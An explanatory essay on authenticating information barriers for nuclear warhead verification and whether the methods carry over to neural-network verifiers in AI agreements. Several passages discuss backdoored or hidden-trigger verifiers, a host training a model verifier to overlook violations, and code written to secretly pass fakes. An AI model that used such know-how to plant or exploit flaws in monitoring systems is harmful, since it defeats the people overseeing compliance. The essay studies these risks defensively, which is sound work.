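# Authenticating a neural-network verifier: why the simple-hardware method for nuclear information barriers does not carry over

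## What an information barrier does and why two rivals must both trust it

An information barrier is a device, together with the procedures for using it, that examines something secret and releases only an agreed, non-secret result. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where one state may have to prove facts about its warheads to another without showing how they work. AI policy researchers now want something similar for agreements on AI development, and several would replace the short program used in the nuclear designs with a neural network.

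### The sealed container

Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its warheads. Its officials present sealed containers, and a foreign visitor has to find out whether each one holds a warhead. The host is the state that owns the secret item, and the inspector is the visitor whom the result has to convince.

*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) describes the risks to both sides. If the host reveals a warhead's design, an adversary could use the details to fine-tune its countermeasures, which would weaken the host's deterrent. If the inspector learns too little, the host can dismantle hoax objects and secretly keep the real warheads. According to the paper, the fear of leaks had kept direct checks on warheads out of practical use for more than fifty years. Agreements that cover only delivery systems avoid this problem, but *Nuclear Disarmament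 Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that they leave large stockpiles of surplus warheads behind.

A detector outside the container can record the radiation that plutonium and uranium emit, but a detailed recording also contains information about the warhead's design. The detector is therefore placed behind an information barrier, which *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes as an electronic or software layer between the raw data and the inspector. Inside the barrier, a component called the verifier turns the measurements into a verdict, usually pass or fail, and the inspector sees only that verdict.

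A verifier can reach a verdict in two main ways. In the attribute method, host and inspector agree on a few properties that a warhead should have, such as a plutonium isotope ratio above some threshold, and the verifier tests for them. The exact value may be secret, but the result is safe to release because it reveals only whether the value exceeds the agreed threshold. The weakness is that something other than a warhead might also have these few properties. The template method instead compares each item with a trusted reference item of the same type, sometimes called the "golden copy".

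A template is useful only if there is good evidence that it is real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* suggests taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, on the reasoning that a state that depends on its missiles for deterrence will have put real warheads on them.

Neither method shows whether the device works as claimed. A compromised barrier could leak the host's secrets or clear fake warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that a barrier shifts the problem of trust from the warhead to the barrier itself. To address this problem, the paper describes a complete measurement chain built without digital logic, firmware or any programmable part.

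### Two checks on one device

The host's check on the device is called certification. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes it as checking that the system presents no safety hazard near nuclear weapons and does not store or transmit anything sensitive. The inspector's check, called authentication, tests whether the device works as agreed and whether anyone could make it give a false result. Some papers use "authentication" for confirming that an object is a real warhead, but here it refers only to checking the device.

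The standard account of how the two checks conflict is *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), a short conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory. In it, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron call either concern on its own "relatively straightforward". A host who cares only about secrecy can build the instrument at home and keep it under guard, and an inspector who cares only about the truth can bring a trusted one. Most safeguards inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency roughly follow the second pattern, with the host getting a chance to certify afterwards.

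Both sides need full confidence in the same box, so each wants to be the last to examine it in private. If the inspector goes last, the host has to consider that the box may now contain a small memory chip or a transmitter. If the host goes last, the inspector has to consider that the box may now pass everything. It may instead contain a hidden trigger, which is harder to find. This is a rare input that makes the box give a false verdict chosen in advance by whoever tampered with it. Further inspections only move the doubt from one side to the other. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* raises the same concern about the host's turn, since certification may involve intrusive access with no inspector present.

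The barrier also makes authentication harder because it hides the readings from the inspector. An experienced user of an ordinary instrument can see its readings and will notice when they look wrong. MacArthur and colleagues point out that a system that excels at protecting the host's information also excels at keeping the inspector from any information that could confirm the host's declaration.

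The host wants total confidence that nothing leaks, while the inspector, under the usual definition of authentication, needs only "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues think this difference matters less than it seems to, because most treaties are reciprocal, so each side acts as both host and inspector, and because either side can veto the design.

Their remedy begins with the design. When they list principles that would help the host and principles that would help the inspector, the lists turn out nearly identical: simplicity, minimal functionality, modules that communicate in simple ways, components open to full inspection, and documentation good enough for an outsider to build a replica. Each side also has to refuse "black boxes" from the other. A black box in their sense is any element of the design, open or covert, that the other party does not fully understand. The procedure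 then runs as follows:

1. Host and inspector develop the device together, and each side gets an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector picks one of them at random for the visit, and one or more to take home. Any others go into storage under joint seal.
4. The inspector's engineers examine the copies they took home, with whatever tests they like.
5. Both sides test the selected copy together at the host's site.
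6. They use it on the real item.

The host continuously watches the copy that will be used on the warhead, so the certification remains valid. The inspector cannot take that copy apart, but learns about it by examining other copies of the same device.

MacArthur and colleagues give no numbers for the third step, but suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector picks one to use and three to take home, all at random. A host who doctors a single copy has a 10% chance that it is the one in use. Doctoring two is the host's best option, but the chance that a doctored copy is in use and none has gone home is still only 2/10 × 6/9, or about 13%. The chance that the inspector takes home at least one doctored copy is about 53%, a risk few governments would want to take. This calculation assumes that engineers who take a doctored copy apart will recognize the tampering. Random selection would give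 no protection if they could examine the copy for a year and find nothing.

The fifth step also has problems. The natural way to test a detector is with a source it has not measured before, but these detectors measure kilograms of weapons material inside the host's own facility. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how an inspector could place a known standard in the device without the host knowing which one it was. They raise the possibility of a generator that imitates the detector's pulses, but this would test everything except the detector. They also concede that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood", and they assume throughout that both governments want the agreement to succeed. The plan is sensible but has several unfinished parts, and nearly all of it depends on a device simple enough to understand completely. The UK and Norway later developed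 their own barrier, which showed how much work that takes.

### A verifier made of parameters

An agreement on AI development would face the same conflict. The host is a state or company that operates a data centre, and the secrets are its models, its code and its customers' data. The inspector wants to know whether the computers are doing anything the agreement forbids. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats this "transparency-security tradeoff" as the central political challenge for some of the agreements it studies. Among other things, it proposes a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations on private data without exposing it.

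Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* for having a machine check the records instead of human inspectors, because people remember what they see, whereas code can be written to keep and transmit only what the job requires. He adds that all parties can inspect code "down to the byte" and prove it correct for its purpose. That is a fair description of a short program, which would be enough for some rules, since checking whether a model is on an approved list is close to a lookup. Other rules concern meaning, such as whether a thousand lines of model output amount to help with a cyberattack, or whether a training set contains forbidden material. Nobody knows how to turn these questions into a short list of thresholds, which is why a neural network might be used.

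A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The program turns an input, such as a text, into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the parameters through many layers, and turns the result into an output. The parameters are set by training rather than written by hand. During training, a computer runs through many examples and repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly until the outputs are good enough. A large language model is a neural network trained on text. Such models have billions of parameters, and a person reading out one per second would need almost 32 years to get through a single billion.

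Scher and Thiergart (2024) were early to suggest using a neural network as a verifier, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A serious evaluation of a rival's model can require repeated experiments with direct access to its weights, and few governments would give a foreign official that much access. A jointly built "evaluations bot" could run the evaluation and output only a non-sensitive result. They guessed that development would take one to four years, and made the idea conditional on systems that are competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries.

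*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives a more detailed design, meant for two hostile states with first-rate cyberweapons. It comes from the same organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Small devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic as hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of the data changes. The inspector receives the hashes while the host keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the host has to bring the matching data into a sealed environment on the host's premises.

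At least three separate sets of computers check the data there. The host trusts one set, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The computers confirm that the data matches the hashes, rerun the original computation to see whether it gives the recorded output, and check that the work complies with the agreement. Nothing leaves unless their results agree. In a simplified description of this design, the inspector's machine is an "auditor computer", and it sends out only a signed message that the exchange complied with the treaty and that the inputs reproduce the output.

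The neural network is used at the screening stage. Cankaya leaves the choice of software open but discusses "inspector agents", language models that review the evidence and return a verdict. He mentions a working demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, in which a version of the model Claude classifies what a set of chips was doing from data such as power use and temperature. He also cites nuclear information barriers as precedent for the sealed environment.

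Random sampling reduces the number of workloads that need checking. If a fraction p of the workloads breaks the rules, n random checks will include at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 checks, that is a 95% chance of catching a host who cheats on 1% of the work, however large the data centre. Like the random choice among ten boxes, the formula assumes that a check finds the violation whenever there is one. If someone has trained the verifier to overlook a certain kind of violation, checking more workloads that contain it does not improve the chance of detection.

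Outside arms control, the case for using a model as a go-between rests on the limits of cryptography. Cryptographic methods already let two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data, but they need an exact mathematical specification of the task and take more resources as the task grows. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose that a capable model could act as the trusted third party for tasks too vague or too large for these methods. The parties agree on the model, the exact prompt, and what may go in and come out. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data unsafely. The model gets access to the company's code and database and can output only YES or NO.

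Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography. In their own test on a small logic task, checking whether a graph coloring was valid, Gemini-1.5-Flash was right only 35% of the time. That model is old and small, and better models weaken the objection. The researchers also assume that someone has already vetted the model and found it free of known vulnerabilities and backdoors (hidden triggers), and a more capable model does not make that assumption any safer. For an inspector facing a hostile state, that vetting is most of the authentication problem.

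Others have since built such systems. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields its contents and can prove to outsiders which code it is running. The model examines private files and may answer only True, False, Unsure or Error. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits. Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking, for instance, whether the code implemented what the paper described. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* presents a second prototype, which runs an open model (gemma4-31b) on a plan that both parties have signed. Its security depends on "a trusted LLM, and a trusted box".

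The narrow output protects the host because, leaving aside side channels such as the timing of the answers, it can reveal at most 80 bits, whatever the model inside does. The host can therefore worry less about what the parameters do. The inspector gets no comparable protection, because a cheating host needs only a single false bit at the right moment. Authentication is therefore the hardest requirement for a neural verifier to meet.

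If a verifier is a short program, a person may be able to follow it and check its whole decision rule. A network with billions of parameters looks much more like the black box that, according to the Los Alamos paper, each side should refuse. Both parties can have the complete file, but neither can identify the numbers that make up the rule. Can an inspector still check such a network as thoroughly as the designers of nuclear information barriers meant both sides to check those barriers?

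## How the UK and Norway built a barrier that both sides could check

In 2007 the UK and Norway began to design an information barrier together. The UK has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, and the two governments say no such pair of states had worked together on this kind of research before. Their programme, the UK-Norway Initiative, tested in practice the joint development that MacArthur and colleagues recommend. Reistad (2016) writes in *Disarmament Verification* that the barrier project's purpose was to learn how to build and maintain joint confidence in verification equipment.

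The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so the British engineers could not show their Norwegian colleagues what a detector records from a real warhead. The partners had to design the whole device without using any information that might help someone build a bomb.

### From the detector to the light

*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper by the two countries for a treaty conference, describes a system made up of a germanium detector and an electronic unit. When a gamma ray strikes the germanium, it frees an amount of electric charge that depends on the ray's energy. The electronic unit records these energies as a spectrum, a count of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies, which appear in the spectrum as narrow peaks.

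Software in the electronic unit then checks whether the peaks match the material the host declared. A green light comes on if they do, and a red light means the material is absent or there is too little of it. The unit deletes all the data it has collected as soon as it has shown the result.

Deletion protects the host, but it also prevents anyone from investigating a surprising result. After a red light, the inspector cannot tell an empty container from one with a weak signal, and the host has no data to argue that the device made a mistake. The partners considered joint design essential because both sides see only a coloured light.

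The unit is light and fairly cheap, and it runs on batteries. The partners built it from standard commercial components and laid it out so that an unauthorized change would be easy to spot. Because the parts are standard, an inspector can also buy the same ones elsewhere and compare them.

### From cobalt to plutonium

The first version of the software tested for cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope unrelated to warheads, because the partners needed a harmless stand-in for an exercise in Norway in June 2009. Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear-armed state that dismantled an "Odin" bomb out of sight, and the UK played inspectors from Luvania, who followed it from one sealed container to the next. According to Mykkeltveit (2012), in *Semiannual Technical Summary*, the teams used the barrier four times during the dismantlement, and each time it confirmed the material. The container did hold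 cobalt, so these results are not evidence that the barrier would have rejected a fake.

Cobalt-60 is also easy to identify, because it has two strong peaks far apart, at 1,173 and 1,332 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Plutonium is harder, because the check must also distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from the plutonium that ordinary power reactors produce. Reactor plutonium contains more of the isotope plutonium-240, which weapon designers try to avoid. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015), the later version of the barrier therefore tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold.

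The usual way to get such a ratio from a spectrum is to compare one peak from each isotope. The number of counts in a peak, C, is the number of atoms N, times the fraction of them that decay each second λ, times the share of decays that emit a gamma ray of that energy b, times the share of those gamma rays that the detector records ε, times the measuring time. Dividing one peak by the other gives:

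N₂₃₉ / N₂₄₀ = (C₂₃₉ / C₂₄₀) × (λ₂₄₀ b₂₄₀ ε₂₄₀) / (λ₂₃₉ b₂₃₉ ε₂₃₉)

The measuring time cancels, and λ and b come from reference tables. If the two peaks have nearly the same energy, ε almost cancels too, because the container walls absorb both kinds of gamma ray about equally. This helps because the inspector may not know what the walls are made of.

The drawback is that peaks of nearly the same energy overlap. For example, two peaks that analysts often use for plutonium lie at about 642 and 646 keV. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, 2021) describes another prototype that used a cheaper sodium-iodide detector, with a resolution of 6% at 662 keV, or about 40 keV. That detector would merge the two peaks into one. Germanium can separate them, but the software still has to fit curves to the spectrum to work out how many counts belong to each peak and how many to the background.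 This gives an inspector considerably more to check than looking for cobalt does.

The partners tried the plutonium version in the autumn of 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from the European safeguards authority Euratom present. They measured samples of a few hundred grams each, with a range of isotope ratios, and then changed the device to make it more accurate. In 2014 they tested the improved analysis on internationally recognized standard samples of plutonium. They used the results to estimate how many false positives and false negatives to expect in a laboratory, but their 2015 paper does not give the figures.

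A single pair of error rates would not be enough, because the chance of a wrong light depends on how close the item is to the threshold. If the errors in the measured ratio follow a bell curve, an item exactly at the threshold gets a green light half the time. That rises to 84% for an item one standard error above the threshold and 98% for an item two standard errors above it. The host may know where its warheads fall on this scale, but the inspector is not supposed to find out. Norway and the United Kingdom thought the more important use of the tests was to work out what a light means when the item's ratio is unknown.

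By the same arithmetic, repeated measurements can leak a little information. If the host allowed 100 measurements of one item and 84 came up green, the inspector could infer that the item's ratio was about one standard error above the threshold. So the two sides must also agree on how many times they will measure each item.

### What each side could check, and when

Checking the barrier starts with a written specification, because an engineer who opens the box needs something to compare it with. The partners recommend that both sides write a thorough one together, covering the data to collect, the analyses to perform and every aspect of the hardware and software. The UK government also ties the authentication of equipment to an agreed specification.

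Each country then built its own prototype from the joint design. The Atomic Weapons Establishment built one in the UK, and the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment built the other in Norway. Both prototypes went through an agreed test programme before the 2009 exercise. The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) reports that a second jointly agreed system followed in 2010. Building the device twice costs more, but it tests the specification well, because a team that has to guess what a line means has found a gap. It also means that the inspector's country has engineers who know the device because they have built one.

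The next check takes place at the host's site. The electronic unit consists of modules that the host can easily replace. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module, and the inspector's engineers can then examine the removed one thoroughly for alterations. After the measurement, every module except the one that processes the data could still be available for checks.

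This exception probably exists because the data-processing module has handled the secret spectrum. Deleting data can leave physical traces in a memory chip, and the host would have trouble proving that none remained, so keeping the module is much simpler. But the module contains the verifier, which means the inspector never gets to examine the hardware that judged the warhead. Confidence in that hardware has to come from examining similar modules.

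The software presents a similar problem, because the instrument runs binary code, which another program produces from the text that programmers write. The partners wrote the software in two languages to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, a high-level language in which a calculation looks fairly similar to the mathematics behind it. A program called a compiler translates the Ada text into binary code, so an inspector who has read the text must either trust the compiler or check its output. The other version is in assembly code, in which each line corresponds closely to one processor instruction. An inspector can compare it with the binary code almost line by line, but has to read many more lines and follow every number through memory.

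Both versions carry out the same analysis, so they should agree on any spectrum. Comparing them can catch programming errors, but it would not expose an error in the shared mathematics. The 2015 paper does not report which version was easier to authenticate. The partners promised detailed reports, and an endnote in Kütt and colleagues lists a 2016 design document for the Ada version on the project's website. The experiment was possible only because the analysis was short enough to write by hand in assembly code.

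### What random selection can catch

The host keeps the module that was used, so the inspector has to rely on examining randomly chosen copies, as in the Los Alamos procedure. In *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues apply the method to single components as well as whole devices. If the copies are identical, whatever the inspector finds is also true of the copy in use.

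Suppose there are N copies and the host has altered k of them. The inspector picks one for use and m others to examine, and the examination always finds an alteration. Cheating works only if the copy in use is an altered one, which has probability k/N, and all m examined copies come from the N − k honest ones. The chance of both is:

P = (k/N) × C(N−k, m) / C(N−1, m)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The earlier example had ten copies, of which the inspector examined three, and the host did best by altering two. If the inspector examines five, the host does best by altering only one:

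| Altered copies | Chance that cheating works | Chance that the inspector examines an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 78% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |

With a single altered copy, the chance P that the cheating works is 1/N, however many copies the inspector examines. Examining more copies makes the host more likely to be caught, but only adding copies reduces P. Reducing P to 1% would take a hundred copies, which is a practical reason to make the device cheap. Repeated inspections also help, since a host who needs to cheat at three separate inspections, each with ten new copies, has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding every time.

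These figures assume that examining an altered copy always reveals the alteration. Suppose the host alters all ten copies in the same way, and the inspector's engineers have a 50% chance of recognizing the change. Engineers who miss it in one of the five copies they examine will probably miss it in the other four. The host's chance of escaping detection is therefore closer to 50% than to the roughly 3% that five independent examinations would give.

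The worst case for the inspector is a fault in the agreed design. Every copy then has the fault and matches the specification, so sampling doesn't find it. Random selection can only detect copies that differ from the design, so it relies on both sides already understanding that design. This matters for a neural network, because the original is hard to understand even though its file is trivial to copy exactly.

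Random selection moves the examination from the host's facility to the inspector's, where engineers have time to take a component apart completely. MacArthur and colleagues do not present the selection itself as authentication. They conclude that size now matters more than complexity, because an inspector can take a small item home and reverse-engineer it, however complicated it is. This assumes that examiners will eventually understand a component if they have enough time and access, which is reasonable for a circuit board.

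The method also requires that nobody changes the chosen copy before the measurement. A host who expects to be able to swap it has no reason to tamper with any of the ten original copies. Every examination can then find no tampering, so the formula no longer describes the risk.

The partners saw how easily this could happen in a second exercise, held in December 2010 at a British nuclear weapons site, this time with the UK playing the host. Mykkeltveit describes how they tried random selection on the seals for a container. The Norwegian inspectors picked two sets of seals and took one away to test until it broke. The other set went into a clear plastic bag, which the host carried and the inspectors were supposed to keep in sight. The selection went well, but at times between selection and sealing, both sides lost sight of the bag. This happened even though nobody was trying to cheat and a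 seal is a far simpler object than a radiation detector.

### What the partners left open

Despite this preparation, the 2009 exercise did not include authenticating the barrier. The host supplied all the equipment inside the dismantlement facility, and the teams only pretended to check it. The inspectors reported high confidence at the end, but this was partly based on steps they had agreed to treat as done.

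The 2010 exercise exposed another weakness. A barrier can only analyse the radiation that reaches it, so false signals could mislead even one that works correctly. For safety reasons, the host limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, and putting on protective clothing took up much of that time. The host also refused to discuss how the container was built. The inspectors could not judge how vulnerable a detector would be in that setting, and they knew too little about the room to rule out that the host might feed the detector false signals.

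The barrier also had the usual weakness of the attribute method, since a correct green light would not prove the container held a warhead. Mykkeltveit reports that the partners hoped to add a test for the plutonium's mass, but such a test needs a threshold, which would require the host to declare something about the mass first.

In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom called the barrier a "research tool". It could recognize weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they warned that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. Delegates from twelve other states without nuclear weapons, and from the United States, had seen the work at a 2011 workshop in London. They widely agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major technical development.

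In *Investigating the method of UK-Norway initiative Information Barrier* (2019), Reistad, Syed and colleagues reran the barrier's published algorithm on plutonium measurements from the device's development. Their preliminary results showed a few discrepancies in how it fitted the peaks, and they concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also analysed how someone might spoof the barrier with other radioactive sources. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (2021), Syed, Hustveit and colleagues applied the algorithm to data from used reactor fuel. Its results agreed well with those of PC-FRAM, an established program for analysing plutonium, although other radioactive materials in the fuel caused some differences.

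Random selection could not have revealed these weaknesses, because they were part of the design both sides had agreed on. The researchers found them because the partners had published the algorithm in detail. The researchers could run it on new data and, because it had separate steps, trace a discrepancy to the step that caused it.

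## How far simplification went with a 1970s processor, and where it fell short

The UK-Norway barrier ran its software on an ATmega2560, a mass-produced chip that contains a small modern computer. Both partners could read the program, but neither had made the chip, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether a chip contains undocumented circuits. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, who study disarmament verification, wanted a processor simple enough to check transistor by transistor. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s design used in early home computers and arcade machines.

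*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) presents a prototype information barrier, the IBX II. It consists of an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s, two custom circuit cards and a sodium-iodide radiation detector. The computer's 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while processors from the early 1990s have millions and current ones have billions. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of working memory.

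### The barriers that came before

Researchers had worked on information barriers since the late 1980s, and most projects named simplicity as a goal. Kütt and Glaser compared the hardware they ended up with:

| Barrier | Main processor | Speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186, plus an FPGA | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| AMS/IB | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS, Windows |
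| TRIS | 586 | Not given | ROM-DOS |
| NG-AMS | x86, plus an 8051 | 12 MHz for the 8051 | Windows XP, plus custom code on the 8051 |
| UK-Norway | ATmega2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, had no general-purpose operating system, but it did contain an FPGA. The user can rearrange the circuits of such a chip after buying it, which gives an inspector one more thing to check. AMS/IB, an American design for a joint project with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, tested six attributes, using four computers to collect data from the detectors and a fifth to combine the results. TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, used the template method and needed two computers.

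NG-AMS's designers simplified part of the system. The barrier was an 8-bit chip with custom software, while the measurements came from a computer running Windows XP. The chip could help assure the host that nothing leaked, but an inspector would still have had to trust the Windows machine.

Kütt and Glaser had made the same kind of compromise. Their earlier prototype, the IBX, ran Linux on a board with 512 megabytes of memory, roughly 100,000 times what the IBX II software needs. Kütt and colleagues called it an interim solution because the manufacturer had not published the board's full design. In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), Glaser blamed the failure of simpler designs on the familiar habit of adding features until nobody fully understands the device. The article counts the UK-Norway barrier among the designs that had "fallen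 victim to complexity".

### Two reasons to trust an old chip

Kütt and Glaser argue that a software backdoor or hidden switch would be extremely difficult to implement in 1970s hardware, because it is thousands or even millions of times less capable than modern electronics. They also argue that it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat a device that nobody had yet designed.

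A weak processor can still be made to give a false verdict, because doing so takes very little computing power. On a 6502, comparing a number with a fixed value takes two bytes of code, and a jump that depends on the result takes two more. Those four bytes could send the program straight to "pass" whenever one range of energies contains almost no counts, and a host could meet that condition by choosing what to put in the container.

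There is also evidence that people can overlook such tricks in short programs. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. In 2015 the task was to write a program for detecting fissile material in a disarmament treaty, with a flaw that would let the host pass off fake warheads as real. *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016) describes the winning entry, which is 66 lines long. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that co-sponsored the contest, announced the result in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, which quotes the organizer, Scott Craver, as saying the code "looks completely innocent, simple, short and readable". NTI added that there was no consensus on how best to develop trusted software.

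The contest only requires that code survive an informal review, and a government would look harder. Instructions for the 6502 are one to three bytes long, so 4,000 bytes come to roughly 2,000 instructions. A team could spend months studying and debating all of them. Being able to review the whole program is a better reason to like the 6502 than the processor's weakness, but it gives confidence only after someone has done the review.

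The argument from age is stronger, as long as the chip really is old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, and total production may have reached ten billion. A host could therefore commission a new chip with an altered circuit and put it in an old-looking package. To detect this, an inspector needs a reference for the correct circuit, and the 6502 unusually has one. The original design files are not available, but the Visual 6502 project reconstructed the complete circuit from high-resolution photographs, and another project used the result to build a working replica from individual transistors.

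Kütt told Princeton Engineering that scientists "can literally check every transistor", and Glaser said it would basically be impossible to build in a backdoor. Both were describing what an inspector could do. The 2019 paper leaves the check itself, which would compare X-ray images with the known circuit, to future work, along with methods for confirming a chip's age. Kütt and Glaser demonstrated that a 6502 can do the job, but they did not authenticate one.

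The rest of the device is also newer than its processor. One custom card carries a modern high-voltage module, and the other has a converter chip that turns the detector's voltage pulses into numbers. Every measurement passes through this chip, so if it produces false numbers, checking all 4,237 transistors of the 6502 will not reveal the error.

### A verdict the reader can recalculate

The IBX II uses the template method, and it reaches a verdict in these steps:

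1. The converter assigns each gamma ray to one of 256 channels according to its energy, and the program adds one to that channel's count.
2. The program stops after 262,144 gamma rays (2¹⁸). At a typical 2,000 per second, this takes a little over two minutes.
3. Welding rods around the detector contain thorium, which emits gamma rays of 2,614 keV. The program finds this peak and rescales the spectrum so that it falls in channel 226. A lookup table corrects remaining distortions in the energy scale.
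4. The program merges the channels into 12 broad bins.
5. It compares the count in each bin, M, with the count for the same bin in the template, T:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the 12 bins

6. The item passes if χ² (chi-squared) is below a threshold that host and inspector have agreed.

Dividing by T allows for chance. Radioactive decay is random, so two measurements of the same object will usually differ. A bin that should contain T counts is typically off by about √T. Squaring that gives T, and dividing by T gives 1, so chance alone adds about 1 per bin, however many counts the bin should contain. A total much larger than the number of bins suggests that the two objects differ.

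An invented example with three bins and 1,000 counts shows the whole calculation:

| Bin | Template T | Item A: M | (M − T)² / T | Item B: M | (M − T)² / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 510 | 0.2 | 450 | 5 |
| 2 | 300 | 285 | 0.75 | 300 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 205 | 0.125 | 250 | 12.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.075 | 1,000 | 17.5 |

With three bins and a fixed total, a genuine item would exceed 14 only about once in 1,100 measurements. With 14 as the threshold, item A passes and item B fails. Anyone with a pocket calculator can check both results and see which bin caused the failure. The device does the same calculation with twelve bins. Most of the work of authenticating the software would probably be checking the counting and calibration, including the lookup table, whose values come from measurements made when the device is first assembled.

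The threshold is harder to settle than the formula. Two genuine warheads of the same type differ slightly because of manufacturing and age. If each bin is 1% above or below the template, it adds 0.0001 × T. With 262,144 counts in total, this comes to 26, on top of about 11 from chance. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold of 30 for the same 12-bin rule, because chance alone pushes a valid item above it only about once in a thousand measurements. A genuine warhead that differed from the template by 1% would usually fail. The two sides would have to raise the threshold for it to pass, and every increase would also make it easier for a fake to pass.

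### What the laboratory tests showed

Kütt and Glaser tested the IBX II on small laboratory sources. The valid item was a pair of cobalt-60 sources, and the invalid item was the same pair with a weak caesium-137 source added. In a similar test of the earlier IBX, Kütt and colleagues had used enough caesium to raise the count rate by about 7%. The IBX II measured each item 150 times, and the χ² values of the two groups were clearly separate, with the threshold of 100 between them. Kütt and Glaser say they set this threshold arbitrarily. By the arithmetic above, it would tolerate differences of just under 2% per bin.

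The most weapon-like object that Glaser and colleagues tested was a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium, measured in 2017, apparently with the earlier IBX. They applied the 12-bin rule to 100 measurements of the ball, and every result was well below 30. They report no measurements of a second, different object, so the results show that the rule would accept the ball but not that it would reject an imitation.

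The same paper also addresses another weakness of the template method, the need to store a secret template. It proposes punching the template's 12 numbers into a card that a simple electromechanical reader can read. The inspector receives only a hash of the card and can use it to check at each visit that the host has not changed the card. The host also punches in extra arbitrary data so that the inspector cannot find the template by hashing guesses.

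Nobody in these tests tried to make the caesium look like cobalt, whereas a cheating host would design an object to reproduce the template. The 12-bin rule cannot distinguish two objects that produce the same 12 totals, however different they are inside. In *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024) call it an open research question whether such signatures are unique, and they model hoax objects that might exploit signatures that are not. According to their institute, IFSH, the findings highlight weaknesses in existing verification systems. In *Mimicking Nuclear Warhead Signatures via Shielding of Radioactive Material*, Lucke, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2026) still describe uniqueness as a challenge.

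Authentication can therefore succeed completely and still leave the inspector with a device that passes a fake. Glaser and colleagues note that such systems are harder to fool than they may appear, and still suggest using them as a first layer, with more thorough measurements of some items later.

### Using physics to hide the secret

All these barriers record the secret and then rely on electronics to hide it. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording it. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Acton (2014) noted that the method potentially reveals nothing to an inspector about a weapon's design.

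Philippe, Goldston and colleagues built a small version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). The system sends a beam of neutrons through an object towards a row of gel-filled tubes. The gel contains tiny droplets, which neutrons can turn into visible bubbles. The bubbles stay in place, so each tube keeps a total of the neutrons it has recorded, with no electronics inside.

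Suppose a tube would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in front of it and 600 with the reference warhead in the way. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes the tube until it contains 400 bubbles. If the inspected item matches the reference, the inspection adds about 600, and the inspector counts about 1,000. The host fills each of the other tubes by a different amount so that they also end up at about 1,000. The inspector knew that number in advance, and the random variation is also what an empty beam would produce, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead.

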